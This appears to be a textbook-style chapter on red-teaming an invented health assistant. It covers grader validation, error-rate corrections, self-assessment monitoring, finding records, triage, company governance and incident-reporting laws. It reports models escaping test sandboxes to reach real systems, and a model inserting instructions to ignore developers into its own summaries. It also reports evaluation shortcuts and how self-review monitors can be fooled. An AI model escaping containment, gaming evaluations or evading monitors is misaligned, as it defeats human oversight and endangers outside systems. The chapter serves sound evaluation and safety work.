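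The third step is to compare the grader's ratings with the human ones. The grader flags 72 of the 84 conversations with a violation and wrongly flags 19 of the other 316. The two pharmacists' results before arbitration are a useful comparison. All these figures are invented.

| | Violations caught, of 84 | Other conversations wrongly flagged, of 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader | 72 | 19 |
| Rater A | 72 | 28 |
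| Rater B | 72 | 8 |

The grader looks about as good as one pharmacist, though the comparison slightly favours the pharmacists because any answer they agreed on was counted as correct. The lead still has to read the 12 violations the grader missed, because graders with equal totals can make different mistakes, and one that overlooks the doses most likely to put someone in hospital is unsuitable even if its totals are good.

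The last step is to keep reading a sample of transcripts by hand once the grader is in use. A grader can fail on a kind of conversation that wasn't in the validation set, and its scores alone won't show this.

Anthropic's guidance also advises against letting a model grade itor related models, because it may share their blind spots. The company doesn't entirely follow this advice. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes tests in which Anthropic's own models grade Claude's responses, with human review as an additional check. Using a related model is more defensible if the developer measures its errors against human ratings and publishes them. Publishing the grader's instructions also helps. When the American and British government institutes tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) included the automated grader's prompt and an appendix on how they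 developed the grader.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that general-purpose models did relatively well at spotting misuse even with a basic prompt, and argues that more powerful models could catch subtler cases. But a grader's accuracy depends on the rule, the model under test and the attacks, so each campaign has to measure it rather than rely on a published error rate.

### From 1,000 flags to about 500 violations

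The automated attacker now holds 10,000 conversations with the same version of the health assistant, and the grader flags 1,000 of them, or 10%. This figure should not be reported as the violation rate, because the grader misses some violations and flags some conversations that contain none. Its sensitivity, the share of real violations it flags, is 72/84 = 0.857. Its specificity, the share of conversations without violations that it passes, is 297/316 = 0.940.

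The flags consist of real violations that the grader caught and safe conversations that it wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The health assistant's violation rate is (0.100 + 0.940 − 1) / (0.857 + 0.940 − 1) = 0.040 / 0.797, or about 5%, which is about 500 of the 10,000 conversations. The grader caught about 430 of these and missed about 70. It also wrongly flagged about 570 (6%) of the 9,500 safe conversations.

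More than half of the 1,000 flags are therefore wrong, compared with only 19 of the grader's 91 flags on the 400 human-written conversations. The grader is no less accurate, but violations are rarer in the new set. There are more safe conversations for each violation, so the same 6% error rate produces more false flags. Anyone who reports how often a grader's flags are right should also report how common violations were in the test.

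The calculation assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on both sets of conversations, which may not hold because people wrote one set and a machine wrote the other. If the grader wrongly flagged 10% of safe conversations in the new set instead of 6%, the same 1,000 flags could appear without any violations. The risk is greatest when the attacker was trained on rewards from the same grader, because training then favours any conversation the grader flags, even by mistake. A planner can reduce this risk by using one grader for the reward and another for the final count.

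Even if the assumption holds, the estimate is rough. Nineteen wrong flags in 316 conversations could come from a long-run error rate of about 4% to 9%. The corrected violation rate would be about 7.5% at the low end of that range and about 1% at the high end. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less, as it only moves the estimate between roughly 4.7% and 5.6%. When violations are rare, human raters can therefore improve the estimate most by checking more safe conversations.

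The pharmacists can test the assumption by reading 100 flagged conversations chosen at random. If the estimate is right, they should confirm about 43. Missed violations are harder to check for, because fewer than 1% of the 9,000 unflagged conversations should contain one. The pharmacists would expect to find only two or three by reading 300 unflagged conversations.

The first campaign found violations in 21% of conversations. The machine's 5% rate doesn't mean that the assistant is safer than that campaign suggested, because the machine succeeded less often per attempt than the ten people did. It still produced about 500 violations, compared with their 84, but many of the 500 may be variations on one fault.

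### A model that reviews its own conversations

After a model is released, it has far more conversations than people can read. In October 2026 Anthropic described a method called self-assessment that helps staff choose which ones to review. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to review the conversation. Claude then records what kind of harm it found, if any, along with a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason.

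Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Claude Fable 5. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they would not show whether both had missed the same kind of misuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment would find 780 of them, but its 1% false-positive rate would add almost 10,000 false flags, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. That is far too inaccurate for a list of offenders, but it would leave reviewers with about 11,000 conversations to check instead of a million, and they can start with the highest priority scores.

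Anthropic used examples written by a more capable model to train Claude to review conversations for violations, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) ("Every chat must pass a secret review!"). In a test of four models, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, each with a 1% false-positive rate. The review adds less than 2% to the computing needed for a conversation, because Claude has already processed the text. A separate safety model can take almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

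Every night the system groups the flags from Claude's assessments by customer and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team, rather than banning them directly. Grouping helps with false positives, because one odd conversation is weak evidence against a customer but dozens are much stronger.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model is checking its own work. If a user has talked Claude into helping with something harmful, Claude may accept the same justification when it reviews the conversation. A small separate classifier understands less, but the user has not spent the conversation persuading it.

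Anthropic can reply that understanding matters too. Since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that the company's other methods missed, and Zhang and colleagues present it as one layer among several. This is a good reason to add self-assessment, but not to remove the independent checks. The 78% figure can't settle the dispute, because it covers all kinds of flagged conversations, while O'Shei is concerned with those in which the attacker has already persuaded the model. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, which seems right, because self-assessment can find subtle cases that a simple filter misses, and a separate system can catch some of the cases in which Claude was fooled.

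Developers can also use a model to search old conversations after something has gone wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, for almost a year, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had held around 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, and people read 62 that it had marked as high-risk and that were not part of red teaming. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which nobody can tell from the flagged ones alone. To estimate that, people would also have to read some conversations that Sonnet 5 did not flag, or test it on conversations they already know to be harmful.

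### Where people still make a difference

Anthropic's own comparison provides evidence for keeping human red teamers. The company sampled attacks by people and by Anvil on its biological weapons classifiers, and had Claude sort them into 54 kinds of strategy. People and Anvil both used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Testing with Anvil alone would therefore have missed a third of the strategies, compared with a ninth for people alone.

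The strategies that only people used had a median score of 0.38, against 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anvil also scored higher on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. Anvil was therefore usually better at making a strategy work, although people contributed more variety. A weak strategy can still be worth recording, because it may work better against the next model. The count of 18 strategies used only by people is approximate, since Anvil may have tried some of them in sessions outside the sample.

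Public contests still produce large numbers of human attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in its contest of November 16 to 27, 2026. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards, and roughly one in four participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. Gray Swan uses such contests to collect attacks for its own tests. The contest had no automated competitor, so its results can't show how many of the successful attacks a machine would also have found.

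People also decide what counts as a success, which can greatly change a result. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, outside experts attacked 22 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic checked the records and found that in nine of these, the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. Only two met Anthropic's definition of success, which required the protected model to do everything. Anvil met that definition in all 24 combinations it tried.

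The strict definition makes sense for testing one model's safeguards. But a criminal wouldn't care which model wrote the code, so the experts' broader count may better reflect the danger to the public. No grader can choose between the definitions, because the choice depends on what the developer wants to know. Oathout and colleagues therefore advise teams to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. They also want cybersecurity experts to judge whether the programs a model builds are dangerous.

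AI models find more than people can check. In six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 possible security flaws in widely used software, but staff could review only about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company describes human checking as the bottleneck. This shows that the developer of a very capable model still wants a person to confirm the results, though it doesn't prove that a model could never do the checking.

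The checking is also becoming harder as models improve. If experts can no longer tell whether an answer is dangerous, their ratings become a poor standard for testing a grader, and the correction formula will give a precise-looking figure based on wrong labels.

Developers are trying to hand over more of the work to AI models. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 1, 2027 that investigates possible cyberattacks on some of its products with little or no human involvement. To find out how often the system is wrong, the company would need people to investigate a sample of the same cases without seeing the system's conclusions.

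## Documenting a finding so that others can check it

The health campaign has found 84 violations, but so far each is only a conversation that pharmacists judged unsafe. The engineer who has to fix the assistant hasn't read any of these conversations, and neither has the person who can delay its release. A good record lets both check each failure without asking the red teamer, whose contract may have ended by then.

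### What goes into a record

OpenAI tells its outside red teamers to write up what they find, usually in a set format. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this commonly includes the prompt and response or the whole conversation, the category of harm, a risk level, and notes on how the red teamer chose that level. A set format makes it easier to turn a good attack into a test that staff can run again. The list leaves out the model version, presumably because OpenAI knows which version it gave the testers, but people who read the record a year later will need it and other details.

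| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | Nobody can check what the user had already told the assistant, or look for a fault that the first reader missed |
| Model version, date and settings | If the fault doesn't reappear, the engineer can't tell whether someone fixed it or the rerun used a different model |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and tools (such as a search of medicine leaflets) | The developer may retrain the model when the cause is one line in the instructions |
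| Policy rule | Readers argue about whether the answer was wrong at all |
| Severity, with reasons | The engineer doesn't know what to fix first, and nobody can correct the level if the reasoning was mistaken |
| Number of attempts | A fault that appeared on the second try looks the same as one that took 2,000 tries |
| Who rated it, and whether they agreed | Readers can't tell whether a pharmacist or the attacker judged the dose unsafe |

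The transcript is the hardest of these to replace. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three incidents it found, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. A list of test scores would probably not have revealed any of them.

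*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team organises its records. Each has five parts: the system under test, the actor whom the red team imitates, the tactics (including the steps needed to repeat the attack), the weakness that made the attack possible, and its impact. The actor can be a criminal or an ordinary user, and recording which one helps readers judge how serious the finding is. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker forces it out of the model.

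The weakness is often the hardest part to fill in. In one of Microsoft's cases, a video application used an outdated software component, which let attackers reach internal resources. The record listed the component, and the application's developers updated and isolated it. In another case, a model refused harmful requests in plain text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared inside an image. The record listed the weakness as insufficient safety training, which could describe almost any failure of this kind, so an engineer can't tell from it what to change. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they have little insight into why a particular prompt works, so labelling this field as a guess is safer unless someone has tested the cause.

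The two formats combine easily because OpenAI's covers the reasons for the risk level and Microsoft's covers the path from a user to a harm. Neither has a field for the number of attempts or for disagreement among raters, so the health campaign's lead adds both fields.

### One complete record

The following record and all its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | No. 3: the assistant overlooks kidney disease that the user mentioned earlier |
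| System | Health assistant, version planned for release, reached through the patient app; standard settings, all safeguards on |
| System prompt and tools | Copy of the instructions attached. Leaflet search available, but the assistant didn't use it |
| Actor | A patient in pain who means no harm |
| Tactic | The user mentions an illness early, then talks about other things before asking for a dose |
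| Policy rule | The assistant must not give a medication dose that would be unsafe for the person described |
| Conversation | Six exchanges in English, full transcript attached. The user mentions kidney disease in the first message and asks about a common painkiller in the last. The assistant gives the usual maximum for a healthy adult and doesn't correct it |
| Severity and impact | P0. Someone with this condition who took that dose for several days could need hospital treatment |
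| Ratings | Red teamer 4: safe answer. Rater A: no violation. Rater B: violation, P0. Arbitrator: violation, P0, because rater A had overlooked the illness |
| Attempts | One of 20 conversations with this kind of user and medicine, of which seven contained a violation |
| Reruns | 3 unsafe answers in 20, with everything before the last answer unchanged |
| Suspected weakness | The assistant gives too little weight to facts from early messages. Not tested |
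| Still unknown | Whether the same thing happens in Spanish or with other illnesses |

The record summarises the dose, while the transcript contains the exact figure for the pharmacists. The record identifies the red teamer by number because two members of the team have kidney disease and may have typed in details from their own medical history.

### Repeating a failure that comes and goes

A model's output is partly random, so an engineer who repeats the conversation may get a safe answer even if the red teamer made no mistake. The record therefore has to show roughly how often the failure occurs.

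The lead estimates this rate by keeping the conversation fixed up to the patient's last question and having the assistant answer that question 20 times. Restarting from the first message would be closer to real use, but the assistant's new replies could differ so much that the patient's later messages no longer made sense. The two methods can give different rates, so the lead needs to record which one they used.

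Three unsafe answers in 20 reruns give an estimated rate of 15%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 36%. The original answer doesn't count towards the 20, because the lead picked this conversation for having failed and including it would make the estimate too high. More reruns would narrow the interval. For example, 15 unsafe answers in 100 reruns would give an interval of about 9% to 23%.

If a failure has probability *p* in each rerun, the chance of seeing only safe answers in *n* reruns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 15%, an engineer who tries five times has a 44% chance of seeing nothing wrong and might reasonably close the case. The engineer would need 19 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05, and 59 reruns if the failure rate were only 5%.

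Some faults can be seen only by measuring how often an output occurs. In one of Microsoft's tests, the red team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying gender. A single picture of a male boss is not evidence of a fault, because the generator has to depict the boss as someone. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand.

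### Whether it can happen, how often, and with what harm

A report that the assistant "gives dangerous doses to people with kidney disease" could mean that it has done so at least once, that it does so at a particular rate, or that patients will be hurt. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

One confirmed transcript is enough to show that the failure can happen. The 20 reruns give a failure rate, but only for the last answer in one conversation that a red teamer wrote. Neither shows how many real patients will have a similar conversation, or whether they will then check the leaflet, ask a pharmacist or take the tablets. To estimate the harm, the developer would need to study what patients do with the answers.

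In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading safety evaluations as scientists read each other's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. For example, a sound test may show that a model can find errors added to published laboratory instructions, but that isn't direct evidence that it can help a user whose own experiment has failed. Comparisons between models need the same care, because when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests.

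Even a rate can be wrong if nobody checks how the model got its score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation of GPT-5.4 by METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts instead of doing the work, and removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

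A rate also depends on how hard the testers tried. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a tenfold increase in the amount of text the models could process improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. It adds that a low success rate can still matter when another attempt is easy to make. For instance, if the 15% rate applied each time, a patient who had the conversation in the record on five evenings would have a 56% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

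### From 84 violations to a report

Eighty-four separate records would be too repetitive for the developer, so the lead merges conversations that seem to have the same cause. In this invented example, that leaves nine findings. The largest covers 31 conversations in which the assistant overlooked an illness, including the one in the record above.

Two conversations can usually be merged into one finding if a single fix would probably resolve both. Similar wording is a poor guide, because answers to two questions about the same painkiller can fail for different reasons. One conversation may also belong to two findings, since in Microsoft's scheme an attack can exploit several weaknesses and a weakness can need several fixes. The merged record links to every conversation, in case a fix resolves only some of them. It takes the highest severity among them, because an average would hide a single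 answer that could put someone in hospital.

The report also has to state what the team did not test, or readers may assume that untested behaviour is safe. The health campaign tested only one rule on one version of the assistant. Only 30 of the 400 conversations were in Spanish, nobody on the team specialised in children's medicines, and no conversation continued over several days. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends stating the intended use that the test represents and any conflict of interest. Here, the developer employs the lead and all the raters or pays them for the campaign.

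ISED also recommends confidence intervals in almost every report. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may not be any better.

### STREAM and the system cards

Developers publish some of their results in system cards, also called model reports. These are summaries by a company that wants to release the product, and outsiders often can't trace a percentage back to the responses behind it. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

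- the danger that the test is meant to inform readers about
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they drew out the model's abilities
- the results
- a comparison, usually with human experts
- how the developer interpreted the results.

Each criterion has a minimum worth half a point and a stricter version worth a full point. For example, a report that relies on human graders meets the minimum if it states whether they agreed well, but needs a suitable statistic, such as Cohen's kappa, for full credit. Other criteria cover the exact model version, the safeguards in use, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. For full credit, developers must also state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability and whether they chose those thresholds before or after the test.

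McCaslin and colleagues wrote this first version for fixed sets of questions about chemistry and biology, and warn that it isn't sufficient for red teaming. Most of the criteria above would still suit the health campaign's report. But STREAM has no criterion for how many red teamers took part or how varied their attacks were, which readers need to know to interpret a campaign that found nothing. STREAM also covers only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a bad test, although readers could at least see that it was bad.

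Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. McCaslin and Righetti had helped write the standard they were applying, though they invited the companies to object. The three researchers had also picked companies with comparatively detailed reports, so reports from the rest of the industry were probably worse.

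One of their examples shows how much a missing explanation can matter. The o3 report used a virology test in a format where each question has one correct option, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format that requires the model to find every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement in a potentially dangerous ability. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio hadn't yet recommended the harder one. But readers also needed an explanation of how the choice of format could affect the scores.

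All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether developers have improved since. By 2026, some of their documents covered matters that STREAM left out. For instance, none of STREAM's 28 criteria concerns evaluation awareness, but the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 both include measurements of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on what the company redacted, on unreleased models and on the limitations of its assessment.

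These additions are useful, but they don't show that developers have filled the seven gaps. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) identified problems with reproducibility, accessibility and accountability in evaluation reports more broadly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project, put 101,843 results for 5,816 models into a common format and found systematic gaps. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI advises outside evaluators to report the exact claim, the system they tested, the number of attempts, the cost, and their checks for misleading results. Readers could reasonably expect OpenAI's own system cards to include the same information.

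### Records that could teach misuse

Details that let an engineer repeat an attack also let a criminal repeat it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a little-known way around a model's safeguards can speed up misuse, and they recommend strict control over who has access. But if a report withholds too much, nobody can judge the test. The Claude Opus 4 report, for example, reports on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gives no sample question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers therefore couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning.

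ISED suggests being open by default and preparing different versions for different readers. The developer gets the full details because it has to fix the fault. Governments and other trusted bodies can get sensitive material under suitable controls. The public gets the purpose, general method and results, without anything that would help someone repeat the attack.

A redacted test question can show readers what kind of task the model faced without teaching them how to do it. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example about modifying a pathogen. They leave out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but keep the question's structure and indicate roughly how long the missing passages are and how difficult the question is compared with others in the test.

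If a detail is too dangerous even for that, STREAM allows the developer to show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Similarly, Anthropic's outside evaluators see confidential material and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is better than asking readers to trust the developer alone, but it works only if the outsiders see enough and are free to disagree in public.

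Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for secrecy: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. A redacted report should mark which reason applies to each cut. Readers are entitled to be more suspicious when a report removes a figure for computing power, which may protect only the company, than when it removes a recipe for a weapon, which protects the public.

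Even harmless test questions can be worth keeping private. Once they are online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass the test without being any safer. ISED therefore recommends holding back part of every test set.

Most of the health campaign's records are safe to share within the company, since the correct dose limits are already on the leaflets. But the tactic in two of the nine findings might also work on questions about poisons, so the lead puts those transcripts in a restricted folder that records who opens them. The summary for other staff describes the tactic only as "the user claims a professional role", which is enough to judge how urgent the finding is but not to copy the attack.

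## Escalating a finding inside the company and to government

The lead of the health testing campaign has nine findings, and the person who can hold back the release may not read the report until Friday. Some of the findings can wait until then. If the model recommended a dose that could put a patient in hospital, the lead should report it by phone the same day and should already know whom to call.

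### Sorting findings by urgency

Triage means sorting cases by how quickly someone has to act on them. The health campaign's planners write their triage rules before testing starts. In the table, the release owner is the only person who can hold back the release, and the duty manager is whoever is on call for the live app. The rules and all the figures for this campaign are invented.

| Severity | Unsafe answers in reruns | Already public? | Whom the lead tells | How soon | Who may stop what |
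|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 (could put someone in hospital) | Any number, even none | No | Release owner, head of engineering | Same working day | The release owner holds the release |
| P0 | Any number, even none | Yes | Duty manager first, then release owner and lawyers | Within an hour | The duty manager switches off the affected answers without asking anyone |
| P1 (could make someone ill enough to need a doctor) | At least 1 in 20 | No | Release owner, engineers | Two working days | The release owner may hold the release |
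| P1 | At least 1 in 20 | Yes | Duty manager, release owner | 24 hours | The release owner may restrict the feature |
| P1 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Either | Engineers | Weekly review | Nobody, unless new evidence raises the severity |
| P2 (probably harmless) | Any number | Either | Engineers | Weekly review | Nobody, unless new evidence raises the severity |

A P0 finding is escalated just as quickly even if the failure never recurs. After twenty safe reruns in a row, the failure rate could still be nearly 14%, which is far too high for an answer that could injure someone.

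A separate rule should let anyone on the team stop a test that seems to be affecting people or systems outside it, because waiting for permission could make the damage worse. The testing itself created the danger when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Finding no. 3, the assistant's failure to take account of kidney disease, shows how much the third column matters. Before release, the two pharmacists disagree about the conversation, and the lead can wait a few hours for the arbitrator because no patient is using the assistant. The arbitrator confirms a P0 on Tuesday morning. Nobody has found the cause yet, but the call shouldn't wait for that, so the lead phones the release owner that afternoon and sends the record with its transcript. The release owner holds the release, as agreed in advance, and confirms this in writing.

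Suppose the campaign missed the fault and a pharmacist finds it in a user's complaint three weeks after launch. If 2,000 conversations a month resemble the one in the record and the assistant fails in 15% of them, it gives about ten unsafe answers a day, so waiting two days for an arbitrator would mean about 20 more. The pharmacist can therefore call the duty manager on suspicion alone, and the manager switches off answers about doses for anyone who has mentioned an illness. If the pharmacist is wrong, some users will have gone without an answer for a day.

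### Who decides at the three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes who decides whether a dangerous model may go ahead. They revise these frameworks often, so it matters which dated version is being described.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. If a model reaches the framework's "High" level of dangerous ability, the company won't deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

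That second rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was also rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on their most advanced models. If OpenAI adopts this as a rule, an evaluator's finding could hold up training as well as release.

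OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes a separate route for incidents. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether it counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact, and the company checks whether it has to tell the authorities. The public document gives no deadline for any of these internal steps and doesn't identify who can switch off a live model.

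| Company and text | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Where staff who disagree can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 (rewrite under way in August 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designate, with oversight by a board committee | The company's Raising Concerns Policy; senior leadership, in disputes over disclosing misalignment |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 (rewritten in February 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after comments from staff and outside experts | The same two people, who share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose directors | An anonymous report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if it concerns that officer |
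| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 (revised in September 2025) | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", with no individual named | No channel in the framework itself |

Anthropic's safety officer shares in the final decision, while OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. Google DeepMind's text is the least useful to an evaluator who wants to know whom to convince. At all three companies, the people who decide are also responsible for commercial success.

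Most findings will never reach these bodies. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Unsafe advice about a painkiller dose fits none of them, so whoever runs the product would usually decide what to do about it. The incident response plan is broader, and a dosing failure in a live product could enter the company's process that way.

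In September 2026 OpenAI added a process for reporting misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its developers didn't intend. Any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident but are overruled can go to senior leadership. That helps if a middle manager blocked disclosure, but does little if senior leadership did.

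A six-day deadline for publishing doesn't help with a failure that nobody has noticed, as the first six cases show. In one, a model wrote instructions to ignore developers' messages into summaries of its own work. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, and the earliest incident dated from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the behaviour as observed in the last six months, so OpenAI may have noticed some cases long after they happened.

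### What companies have to report to governments

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The AI Act sets a general duty, and a voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", one of four kinds described below | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 1, 2026 |
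| New York, RAISE Act | Incidents defined largely on California's model | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of January 1, 2027 |
| EU, AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; under the code, from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty in force since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |

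SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its four kinds of incident are:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

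The last kind does not include behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Most test findings aren't reportable incidents under any of these rules, because no one outside the test has been harmed. None of the health campaign's 84 violations would qualify, even if the developer were large enough for the laws to apply. A red teamer's method for extracting weapons instructions is a serious finding, but it alone isn't a reportable incident in California either.

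The answer could change after release if, for example, a patient takes the dose in finding no. 3 for several days and ends up in hospital. California's law would still not require a report, because a single overdose isn't a catastrophic risk. Under the EU rules, the overdose could count as serious harm to a person's health if the assistant runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The code would then give the model's provider 15 days to report it, or ten if the patient died. A developer that builds on another company's model should therefore tell that company quickly. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may impose further duties.

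These rules don't clearly cover the six misalignment cases, which are more serious than ordinary bugs. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing the cases voluntarily because the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards. A model that hides its mistakes during training might fit California's fourth kind of incident, but only if the behaviour also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and has an obvious interest in the answer.

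### How a serious finding gets lost

A finding can come to seem less severe each time someone passes it on. For example, Richard Feynman's appendix to the 1986 report on the Challenger space shuttle accident noted that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. No comparable study has followed severity ratings through an AI company, so we can only conjecture that the same thing happens there. If three people pass on each P0 in turn, and each has a 20% chance of softening it, only about half of the P0s will arrive as P0s.

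A related problem is that information may never reach the top of the company. According to Lawfare, OpenAI's board tried to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, citing a lack of trust that he would candidly share safety-relevant information. The directors' belief doesn't establish that he withheld a particular finding. To keep findings from being softened, the health campaign lets only a pharmacist lower a severity rating, with written reasons, and the release owner sees both the original and the new rating.

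Findings also stall when no one person is responsible for acting on them. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Posting a finding in a channel shared by 40 engineers may have a similar effect, although people in an office have more time to think than people in an emergency.

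Reorganisations can create the same uncertainty. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute doesn't show that any finding was lost, but an evaluator needs to know who is currently responsible for a risk.

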